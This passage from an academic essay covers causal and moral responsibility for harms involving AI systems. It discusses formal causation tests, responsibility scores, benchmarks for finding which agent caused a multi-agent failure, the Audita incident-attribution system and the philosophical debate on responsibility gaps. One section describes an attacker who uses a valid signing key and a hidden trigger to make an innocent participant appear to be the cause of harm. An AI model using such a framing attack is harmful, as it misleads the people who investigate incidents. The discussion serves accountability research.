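| A tester skips a safety test, and the supervisor never reads test reports. Either omission would have let the fault through. | Neither omission was a cause | Usually neither is liable, even if both had a duty to act |

In the first two cases, each person can point to the other fire and say that the house would have burned down anyway. Courts reject this excuse when people start fires, but they mostly accept it for omissions. This matters for AI-enabled systems because many oversight failures are omissions. The tester can truthfully say that nobody would have read the result, and the supervisor can truthfully say that there was no result to read.

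The but-for test also counts too many omissions as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Spanish Armada would not have lost to England if Martian spaceships had come to help it, so by this test their absence was a cause of the defeat. Someone has to choose which omissions to consider, which in practice means deciding who had a duty to act. The law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, unless the person had a special status, had taken on the task or had created the danger.

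### Two better tests

The best-known legal alternative is the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from an idea of Hart and Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. Porter and colleagues suggest using it for causal responsibility. Each of the merged fires counts as a cause, because one fire and a house that can burn are enough for the house to burn down, and the house alone is not. It doesn't matter that the other fire belongs to another sufficient set.

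The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, so the test seems to make Claire's poisoning a cause. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that adding this does not make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way.

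Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition in 2001 that avoids this difficulty by requiring an explicit model. The investigator represents each relevant event as a variable and writes an equation showing which other variables determine it. It is then possible to change one event and calculate what would have followed. Halpern and Pearl later revised the definition, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it to three conditions:

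1. The supposed cause and the harm both happened.
2. If the supposed cause had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the harm would not have happened. The investigator may choose which facts to hold fixed, or hold none.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of a forest fire if dropping the match is enough.

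In symbols, let *X* be the supposed cause, with actual value *x*, and let *φ* be the harm. *M* is the model and *u* the background circumstances. *W* is the set of facts held fixed, with actual values *w*. Then *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* when:

- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ *φ*
- AC2: for some *W* and some other value *x′*, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*
- AC3: no smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2

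The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and the square brackets mean "set these values and recalculate".

AC2 correctly separates the fire that burned the house from the one that arrived too late. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the second fire burned nothing and removes the first fire, the house survives, so the first fire was a cause. Removing the second fire never saves the house, whichever actual facts the investigator holds fixed, so it was not a cause. When the two fires merge, the house survives only if both are removed, so the 2015 definition treats the two fires together as the cause and each one as part of it. Earlier versions let the investigator suppose the other fire was absent, which makes each fire a cause in its own right.

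### From yes or no to a number

All these tests sort events into causes and non-causes, with nothing in between. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), extended the Halpern–Pearl definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the fact being scored alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

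Suppose a city's ambulance service uses software to plan routes. The software sends an ambulance to a bridge that closed the week before, and the patient dies during the detour. The road data was out of date, a clerk had missed the weekly review that would have corrected it, and the software didn't warn dispatchers that the data was old. Correcting any one of these three failures would have saved the patient, so for each failure *k* is 0 and the score is 1.

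A month later the service installs a faulty update, and the software crashes for an hour. The service's rules allow an update if either the operations manager or the safety officer approves it, and both approved this one. If the manager alone had refused, the update would still have gone ahead. The manager's approval would have been decisive if the safety officer had refused. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and the manager scores 1/2. The safety officer scores 1/2 for the same reason.

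The scores add up to 3 in the bridge case, 1 in the update case and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. They are not shares of a whole, so a total of 1 is a coincidence. The clerk's score of 1 means only that the patient would have lived if the clerk had done the review. It does not mean that the clerk should pay all the compensation, and dividing the score by three would not produce a fair portion either.

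An organisation could exploit the formula. If the ambulance service let any one of ten managers approve an update, and all ten approved a faulty one, each would score 1/10. Adding unnecessary approvals would therefore lower everyone's score without making anyone more careful. If the rules required all ten approvals, each manager would score 1 for the same conduct, so anyone who reads such a score needs to know the approval rule.

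Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". He mentions alternatives, such as halving the score with each additional change or giving some variables more weight. Under the original formula, a voter with one vote can score 1/2 even when an ally controls 1,000 votes, provided the ally could have split them. Halpern reports some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the formula, though later research suggests that people also consider how many different changes would have made an event decisive.

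The score also depends on which hypothetical situations the investigator allows. If one fire reaches a house before another, the first scores 1 when the investigator may imagine the second reaching the intact house and failing to burn it. An investigator who considers that absurd has to imagine instead that nobody started the second fire. That counts as one change, so the first fire's score falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with two children throwing stones at a bottle.

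### Finding the faulty agent

Researchers have tried to automate such investigations in systems where several AI agents work together, each taking actions such as searching the web or running code. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 such systems. For each log, human experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. This is essentially the but-for test, with a rule to choose the earliest cause when there are several.

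Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labelling, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before they discussed the doubtful ones.

Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o investigate the same failures. It was best at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once, and was correct 53.5 per cent of the time. It was best at finding the decisive step when it went through the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

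Results have improved much since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) reported that its method, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, found the right agent in 71.2 per cent of logs from automatically generated systems and the right step in 55.2 per cent. Better models account for much of the progress. With Opus 5, the old step-by-step method found the right step in 42.4 per cent of these logs. With GPT-4o, its accuracy had been 15 per cent, or 26 per cent when the model was given the correct answer to the task.

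Logs from a mature, hand-designed system remain much harder to analyse. The new method found the right agent in 63.8 per cent of them, compared with 72.4 per cent for a rival method called CHIEF. It found the right step in 29.3 per cent, which equals the best earlier results, so an investigator who relied on the best of these tools would still look at the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten.

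A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the doubt about labels. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those where the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on single-agent runs as "nearly saturated", meaning that these runs are now too easy to be a useful test. Failures with one inserted error are also simpler than many real ones, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this benchmark some runs have several acceptable answers.

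A more basic objection is that an outcome may have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites research arguing that asking for one is often ill-posed. In the bridge case, Who&When's labelling rule would select the first of the three failures and ignore the other two.

### Audita: grading an incident and replaying it

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to replace the single culprit with a score for everyone involved. Their system is meant for places such as factories and warehouses where AI models command robots. An investigation has six steps:

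1. Every participant, which may be a planning model, a robot controller or a human supervisor, signs each message it sends. The message lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it should have. The system seals the messages in a tamper-evident log.
2. The operator defines the harm precisely, for example as a robot coming closer to a worker than the safety limit allows. Audita follows the references backwards from the harm and collects every verified message that led to it.
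3. Audita checks whether each message had its stated effect and whether that effect reached the outcome. If a safety lock stopped a command from moving the robot, the command scores 0 and goes no further.
4. Audita grades the remaining messages under Halpern's 2015 definition. The score is 1 divided by the number of events in the cause plus the number of facts held fixed. An omission counts only if a register of duties required the participant to act.
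5. Audita reruns the incident without the supposed cause. If the harm does not become less likely by a margin set in advance, Audita does not report that cause.
6. The final report states separately what duty each participant had, whether the participant breached it, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how serious the harm was. These are the elements of negligence in law.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. Three models worked on each problem, and a fourth, the aggregator, combined their answers. Du and Chen measured how far each method's scores were from the correct ones. The version of Audita that did not see the correct answers had an error of 0.159. The closest competing method, which used Shapley values (a way of dividing a total among contributors, taken from game theory), had an error of 0.223, and a language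 model that named a single culprit had an error of 0.589. With the smallest model, the Shapley method did better than Audita.

The second test used simulated accidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's scores were exactly right for every type of accident. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, it assigned no blame, but language models asked to judge the same accidents assigned blame every time, even though the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. An organisation that has a chatbot investigate its accidents therefore risks blaming someone when nobody was at fault.

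Du and Chen worked out the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility that Audita applies, so its perfect scores show that it calculates the definition correctly, but not that the definition is a good account of responsibility. The results also depend heavily on the register of duties. In the mathematics test, 138 of 145 failures had two contributors: a model that made a mistake and the aggregator, which had a registered duty to handle the answers properly. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70 per cent of cases.

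Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every component can be replayed exactly | Repeated replays provide only statistical evidence. This is the normal situation with commercial models on another company's servers. |
| All influence between participants goes through the record | Audita misses the rest. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though none of it shifted to the wrong participant. |
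| Nobody steals a signing key | Audita attributes the thief's messages to the key's owner |

The first assumption fails for people as well as for commercial software. An investigator can rerun a robot controller with a different instruction, but cannot replay a dispatcher's decision to see whether a warning flag would have changed it. Audita also loses its advantage when it has only an ordinary log, which does not allow replay. On Who&When, which has only such logs, it identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than language models prompted to judge the same logs.

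### Why interacting parts resist measurement

These methods can handle interactions between two known parts. In the hospital where two corrections each subtracted ten points from older patients' urgency scores, undoing either one would have restored the right score. Each correction therefore scores 1 for its contribution to the woman's wait.

Emergent behaviour is harder to analyse when it arises from many small choices. Suppose a company has 400 delivery vans, and software in each van picks the quickest route. One morning all 400 choose the same street and block an ambulance, although 100 vans would have been enough. Removing any one van would change nothing. A van would become decisive only if 300 others were elsewhere, so each van's choice scores 1/301, which is correct but too small to be of use to an inquiry.

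The more important decision was probably the company's choice to let every van follow the same live map, with no limit on how many could enter a street. If a limit would have prevented the jam, the decision not to set one scores 1. But the calculation includes that decision only if an investigator has thought to make it a variable. Halpern gives the example that a model of lung cancer with no variable for smoking can't be used to identify smoking as a cause.

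Feedback adds another difficulty. As vans enter the street, traffic slows, the map changes, and the next van may take a different route. Halpern restricts his definition to models without feedback, in which two events cannot influence each other. An investigator can work within this restriction by using a separate variable for each moment, such as van 12's route at 9:05. But recording the routes of 400 vans every minute for half an hour would take 12,000 variables.

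Models of that size are far too large for exact calculation. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of possible causes grows. Du and Chen found that Audita's computing time roughly doubled with each additional candidate, from about one second for eight candidates to about a minute for fourteen. At that rate, analyzing an incident with thirty candidates would take about 47 days, and one with forty would take more than a century.

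Faster computers would not settle disputes about what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. To decide whether destroying it made a difference, a court has to guess whether anyone would have thought to throw it, and thrown it soon enough and far enough. The Minab note raises similar doubts, because even if it had reached the target database, someone would still have had to act on it.

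It can also be unclear which alternative to compare the decision with. Without the four-minute limit, Mr Odell's caseworker might have had six minutes or thirty. Six might have led to the same refusal, while thirty might have been enough to ask for a payslip. The tribunal would have to choose one, and its choice could determine whether the limit counts as a cause.

There is no agreement on the right definition of causation either. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that Pearl's work inspired dozens of variations but no consensus, and proposes twelve more. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one. He accepts that two reasonable models can give different answers, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better. Prompting that argument seems to be the best use of these methods in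 an inquiry. A tribunal can question a published model line by line, but it should be suspicious of a score of 1/2 that comes without a model.

### A cause is not yet a culprit

Mr Odell's employer and the head of the benefits office both score 1 for the refusal of his claim, although the employer was blameless and the head of the office knew the error rate. No formula that counts only causes can reflect this difference.

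Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, but they offer a second number, the degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, since each thought there was a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot. An inquiry could base the calculation on what people should have known instead of what they did know, but the method does not determine which it should use.

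Someone can arrange for an innocent participant to become a cause of harm. Du and Chen describe an attacker with a valid key who behaves normally until a particular colleague's message appears, then sends a harmful command. The harm therefore does depend on the colleague's message. Such attacks raised the innocent participant's score to 1 in all 600 trials. Audita never found that participant culpable, because it requires proof, beyond causation, that the accused breached a duty of their own.

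This protects people who follow the rules, but its results depend on how good the rules are. If the ambulance service had never made the weekly map review anyone's job, the missed review would not appear in Audita's register, and no one would be in breach for missing it. The manager who should have assigned the job would not be in breach either, unless someone had registered that duty too.

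## Control and foresight: is there a responsibility gap?

An inquiry that finds a person's decision contributed to a harm may still have to decide whether that person deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had enough control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what might follow. AI systems that learn from data cast doubt on whether people meet either condition, because even the engineers who build them often cannot tell what they will do in a particular case. There is a responsibility gap when such a system causes harm and someone seems to deserve blame, but no person meets both conditions.

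### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict or control some of what those machines do.
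3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for that behaviour.

Matthias bases the first premise on how people treat ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, so it passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole. People treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

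The second premise concerns machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the technician. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, the manufacturer cannot eliminate the errors without stopping it from learning.

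Many current systems, including most language models, do not learn in this way while people use them, so the lift is a poor comparison. But Matthias also based the second premise on how neural networks store what they have learned. They store it in a large set of numerical weights, and people mostly find out what a network will do by testing it. That is still true of a model whose weights never change after release. Porter and colleagues also accept that the people who build and use AI meet the conditions of control and knowledge less obviously than people usually do.

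But makers often know how frequently their machines fail, which weakens the premise. Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He argues that this statistic does not help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. In a note, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter, while his critics think it is the main issue.

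### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead, and rejects each candidate.

The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the army may have sent it into battle anyway. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

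The commanding officer is a more natural choice. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, and armed forces prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. He thinks blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

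The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can hold it responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer like this. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and an army could no longer use it to spare soldiers.

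Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing enemies without meeting this condition treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

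The argument applies only to a machine that is independent enough that the officer is no longer responsible for its actions, but not enough of a person to be responsible itself. Sparrow compares such a machine to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions without being fully responsible for them. Few current systems fit this description. In his later article *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow places the problem at the upper end of autonomy. The network in the farm truck example could not attack without the commander's authorisation, and the public evidence about Minab points mainly to decisions by people.

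### Four gaps, and a desire to punish

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that this debate has concentrated on one of at least four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
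| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why diagnostic software reached its result |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to a forum | A welfare agency relies on a contractor that cannot or will not explain its software's mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or their ability or will to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

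A better explanation tool might help the doctor, but it would not make anyone culpable for the car crash or help the manager, who needs to change how she understands her job. The translation engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed thought bias was his client's concern. His case is a real example of a gap in active responsibility, and it had nothing to do with whether anyone could predict the software's behaviour.

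Matthias and Sparrow write about the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think learning machines created even this gap, since large bureaucracies can also produce harm without a culprit when many people contribute. But they think AI widens the gap by adding participants and making outcomes harder to foresee.

The philosopher John Danaher described another problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). People who suffer a serious injury tend to want someone punished. If a robot injured them and no person is culpable, nobody deserves the punishment they want. Danaher calls this the retribution gap. One danger is that people will punish someone anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite this search for a scapegoat as a reason to worry about gaps in culpability. Mr Odell's caseworker, whose name is on the refusal, would be an easy target.

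### Must the commander control the particular strike?

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) challenges the claim that commanders lack control. In the paper's example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

Under his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without that order. The commander therefore did not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have attacked someone else or nobody. But the commander did control whether people in the region faced the risk of a wrongful attack, because no drone would have been there without the order.

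Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. A commander may have much better intentions than the killer, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader wanted both to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision.

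He gives a similar answer about foresight. The commander could not have known that the drone would bomb these soldiers on this day, but anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes misidentify its targets. Armed forces also test new weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction.

This reply shows that the commander has something to answer for, but it is less clear whether it shows that the commander deserves blame. Himmelreich argues that the commander controls whether "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is little more than control over whether the drone sets out. Suppose one commander sends a thoroughly tested drone to a remote area where no one is likely to surrender. Another sends the same drone to a front where hundreds are surrendering, despite having read a report that the drone cannot recognise a white flag. Both took a risk they must explain, but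 only the second was reckless. Himmelreich accepts that blame depends on such details. His argument therefore removes one obstacle to blaming commanders, but a careful commander could still be blameless.

A more general reply to Matthias is that those who deploy an unpredictable system can foresee that it will make mistakes. The company that installed the learning lift knew this and chose it anyway. This is a strong reply when the risk was unreasonable, but a company that knowingly takes a reasonable risk does nothing wrong, so in that case no one is to blame on this account.

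Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller are content with that result. Simpson and Müller, as reported by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, point out that well-built bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept harm from AI on similar terms if its makers reduce the overall risk, minimise the risk to each person and keep failures as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions for AI are. Engineers can learn from a long record of bridge failures, whereas a team that deploys a new model may have only a few months of tests, which makes it harder to tell whether the team was careful or lucky.

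Another response is to assign responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the relatives of the dead soldiers someone to question, and a general who had to sign might demand better tests. But a signature cannot make a general culpable if the weapon fails despite every precaution, so punishing the general would be more like calling in a guarantee than blaming a wrongdoer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies instead on the existing chain of command, which divides responsibility among people at different levels. This has the advantage of matching responsibility to what each person decided.

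### Those who deny the gap, and those who accept it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. Philosophers distinguish several parts of this practice, such as judging what an action reveals about someone, asking for reasons, and expressing resentment. The lift's manufacturer might owe the executive an explanation and a repair even if resentment would be out of place. Tigard's approach usefully counters the inference that if nobody deserves blame, nobody has to do anything. It is less effective against Matthias's narrower claim, because owing an explanation and a repair is different from deserving blame.

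Contrary to Matthias, Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm and the hard part is dealing with so many of them. This describes the benefits office better than a gap does, since the engineer, the head of the office and whoever set the four-minute limit all bear some responsibility. In practice an abundance can look much like a gap, because each person can blame the others. But the remedies differ, because an inquiry faced with too many candidates needs a way to divide responsibility between them and would waste its time designing a new kind of responsibility for machines.

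Herman Veluwenkamp thinks the concept of a responsibility gap is defective. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he proposes replacing it with two concepts: epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowledge, and control misalignments, which concern whether the right people have the right kind of control. Minab shows why it is useful to treat problems of knowledge separately. The public does not know who, if anyone, read the 2019 note about the school. Someone may deserve blame for ignoring it, and opening the files could show who. But if everyone acted with reasonable care, there would be no culprit to find.

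Others accept that gaps may exist but question whether they matter. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that those who worry about gaps need to say more precisely when one occurs and explain why it would be bad. He is unconvinced by the worry that gaps have harmful consequences and by Sparrow's claim that they make a war unjust.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position makes no sense because a responsibility gap that bothers nobody is as incoherent as a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about the words, but Königs could stop saying "gap" and still maintain that a harm without a culprit is sometimes tolerable, as most people believe about bridge failures. Whether a particular harm is tolerable depends on how serious it was and how hard people tried to prevent it, not on the meaning of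 "gap".

Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor a burden that no one should have to bear, but someone still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. The family of the patient who died may reasonably want to question that person.

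### The drunk driver and the tracing principle

A drunk driver hits a pedestrian. At the moment of the crash his reactions are too slow for him to stop, so in one sense he has lost control of the car. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses him. The tracing principle explains why: he is responsible for the death because it resulted from an earlier choice that he did control. He decided to drink when he knew he would be driving home. (The principle concerns who deserves blame, whereas traceability is a property of records.)

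The tracing principle offers Matthias a direct answer, which is that people who deploy a learning machine may lack control when it causes harm, but they had control when they decided to deploy it. Himmelreich notes that a supporter of tracing could hold the commander responsible for the particular bombing, and not only for taking a risk. However, the drunk driver's choice was already wrong when he made it, and everyone knows what drunk driving can lead to. A decision about AI may not be wrong when it is made, and its possible harms may not be widely known.

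In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that tracing explains much less than philosophers had assumed, because people often cannot foresee where their choices will lead. In his best-known example, a teenager named Jeff notices that unpleasant boys are popular and deliberately makes himself unpleasant. It works, and the habit sticks. Years later, Jeff is a manager who has to lay off some employees, and he is rude to them without noticing. People would normally blame him. If his behaviour is now automatic, then under the tracing principle his responsibility must come from the choice he made as a teenager. But at fifteen he could not reasonably have foreseen that he would one day mistreat these employees.

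John Martin Fischer, whose account of control Matthias had used, and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome too precisely. Jeff could not have foreseen this conversation with these employees, but he could have foreseen that becoming an unpleasant person would lead him to treat people badly, and they argue that this is enough. The drunk driver does not know whom he will hit or on which street either. Where someone could not have foreseen the outcome even in general terms, Fischer and Tognazzini think the person may not be responsible for it, or may be responsible because of something other than the earlier choice.

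In a hypothetical case, a designer develops a wristband that uses a trained model to estimate how tired a runner is. Early versions show a blank screen when the sensor loses contact with the skin. Users complain, so she has the software repeat the last good reading instead. The worst she expects is a badly planned training session. Eight years later, a haulage company licenses the software to decide which drivers are fit for a night shift. One driver's band slips loose in the afternoon, and when he starts work at ten that night, the software repeats its earlier reading that he is rested. At three in the morning he falls asleep at the wheel and kills a motorcyclist.

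One can argue for Vargas's view that the designer had no more reason to think of lorry drivers than Jeff had to think of layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini would look for a more general description of the outcome. The designer could have foreseen that someone would mistake an old reading for a current one, which is what happened. But foreseeing that mistake is far from foreseeing a death on the road. A still more general description, such as "someone may come to harm by relying on this software", would cover the death, but nearly every designer could foresee that much about nearly every product. A foresight requirement would therefore excuse almost everyone if the outcome is described precisely and almost no one if it is described vaguely.

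One way to choose between descriptions of the outcome is to ask whether foreseeing it in those terms would have given her a good reason to act differently. Foreseeing that her software might somehow hurt someone would not have helped her decide what to change, but foreseeing that users would mistake an old reading for a new one would have, because she could easily have displayed the time of the reading. She therefore deserves some criticism for a misleading display, but it would be harsh to blame her for the death. The haulage company deserves more blame because it chose the new use, knew that lives depended on it, and could have discovered the fault by loosening a band.

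The wristband designer's responsibility changes if she learns about the haulage contract before the crash and says nothing. Staying silent is a new decision, made with much better information, so an inquiry no longer has to rely on what she could have foreseen when she designed the wristband. A designer's responsibility may therefore depend less on the original design choice than on what she learned afterwards and whether she could still warn anyone.

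Records from the time of the decision help show what people foresaw, because people who know the outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. The data engineer in Mr Odell's case wrote "Exceptions rare, revisit later" next to the income rule. The engineer had not thought of Mr Odell's holiday pay, but had expected that some deposits would not be ordinary wages. The software was also doing the job it was built for. Tracing part of the blame to the engineer is therefore much easier than tracing the motorcyclist's death to the designer.

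### What facts can settle, and what they cannot

Some of these disagreements are about AI systems. Whether makers could have foreseen a failure depends on which errors tests can reveal, whether the errors fall into recognisable types, and how much the system's behaviour changes in a new setting. People who chose an unpredictable system also have a weaker excuse if a simpler, more predictable one would have worked nearly as well. Matthias, however, assumes that society cannot do without learning machines for tasks such as medical diagnosis and traffic control.

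DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), an essay from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, also treats predictability as the central problem. It argues that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, because fear, memory and time pressure shape them. An AI-enabled system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which provides evidence for holding a commander to account. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI must make responsibility harder to establish. A log can show what warnings the commander had seen, and so whether the commander met the condition of knowledge, but it cannot show that the commander should have foreseen a failure that no test had revealed.

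Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect designers and operators to take less care if they can regularly escape blame, and Danaher expects injured people to look for scapegoats. Psychologists could test both predictions, and the results would help show whether Königs is right to doubt that responsibility gaps do much harm.

The dispute between Matthias and Himmelreich is different because more testing would not settle it. They disagree about how specific a person's control and foresight must be. Suppose engineers measured the drone's error rate exactly and gave it to the commander. Himmelreich would say that the commander knowingly imposed that risk and must answer for it. Matthias could reply, as he did about the lifts, that knowing an error rate gives nobody control over a particular error.

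The answer may depend on what blame is for. If its purpose is to make people careful, it makes sense to judge commanders by the risks they accept, whether or not a particular mission goes wrong. If blame expresses justified resentment towards someone who did wrong, a commander who took every reasonable precaution does not deserve it, even if the result is terrible. If the aim is to support the victims, compensation may do more than blame, and strict liability can provide it without proof of fault.

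*Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the debate to an older disagreement about reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude. Some theories start from these attitudes and ask when they are appropriate, while others first ask whether a person meets the conditions for responsibility and only then whether resentment is justified. If a bereaved family is angry at a commander, a philosopher of the first kind can treat that anger as evidence about who is responsible. A philosopher of the second kind would find the anger understandable but would not count it as evidence before establishing what the commander controlled and knew.

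## The person who supervises the system, and the blame that falls there

Many laws are meant to keep a person responsible for automated decisions by requiring someone to review or approve them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents on such oversight, mostly laws and bills. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

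Lawmakers hope to combine the strengths of software and human supervision. Software treats similar cases alike, and a person can notice mistakes and unusual circumstances, such as Mr Odell's holiday pay. An unhappy claimant also has someone to question.

To do this, a supervisor needs enough time to look at the case, information from outside the system, the skill to recognise a wrong answer, and the authority to refuse it. Mr Odell's caseworker had the authority, but only four minutes and no bank records. Even experts can lack information. A radiologist interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) wanted his software to warn him when a scan did not match its training data, but it did not. Authority can also be weaker than it looks. A recruiting director in the same study said that anyone who disagrees with the software's recommendation has to explain themselves to the team.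 Accepting the recommendation takes little explanation, so a busy person has a good reason to accept it.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

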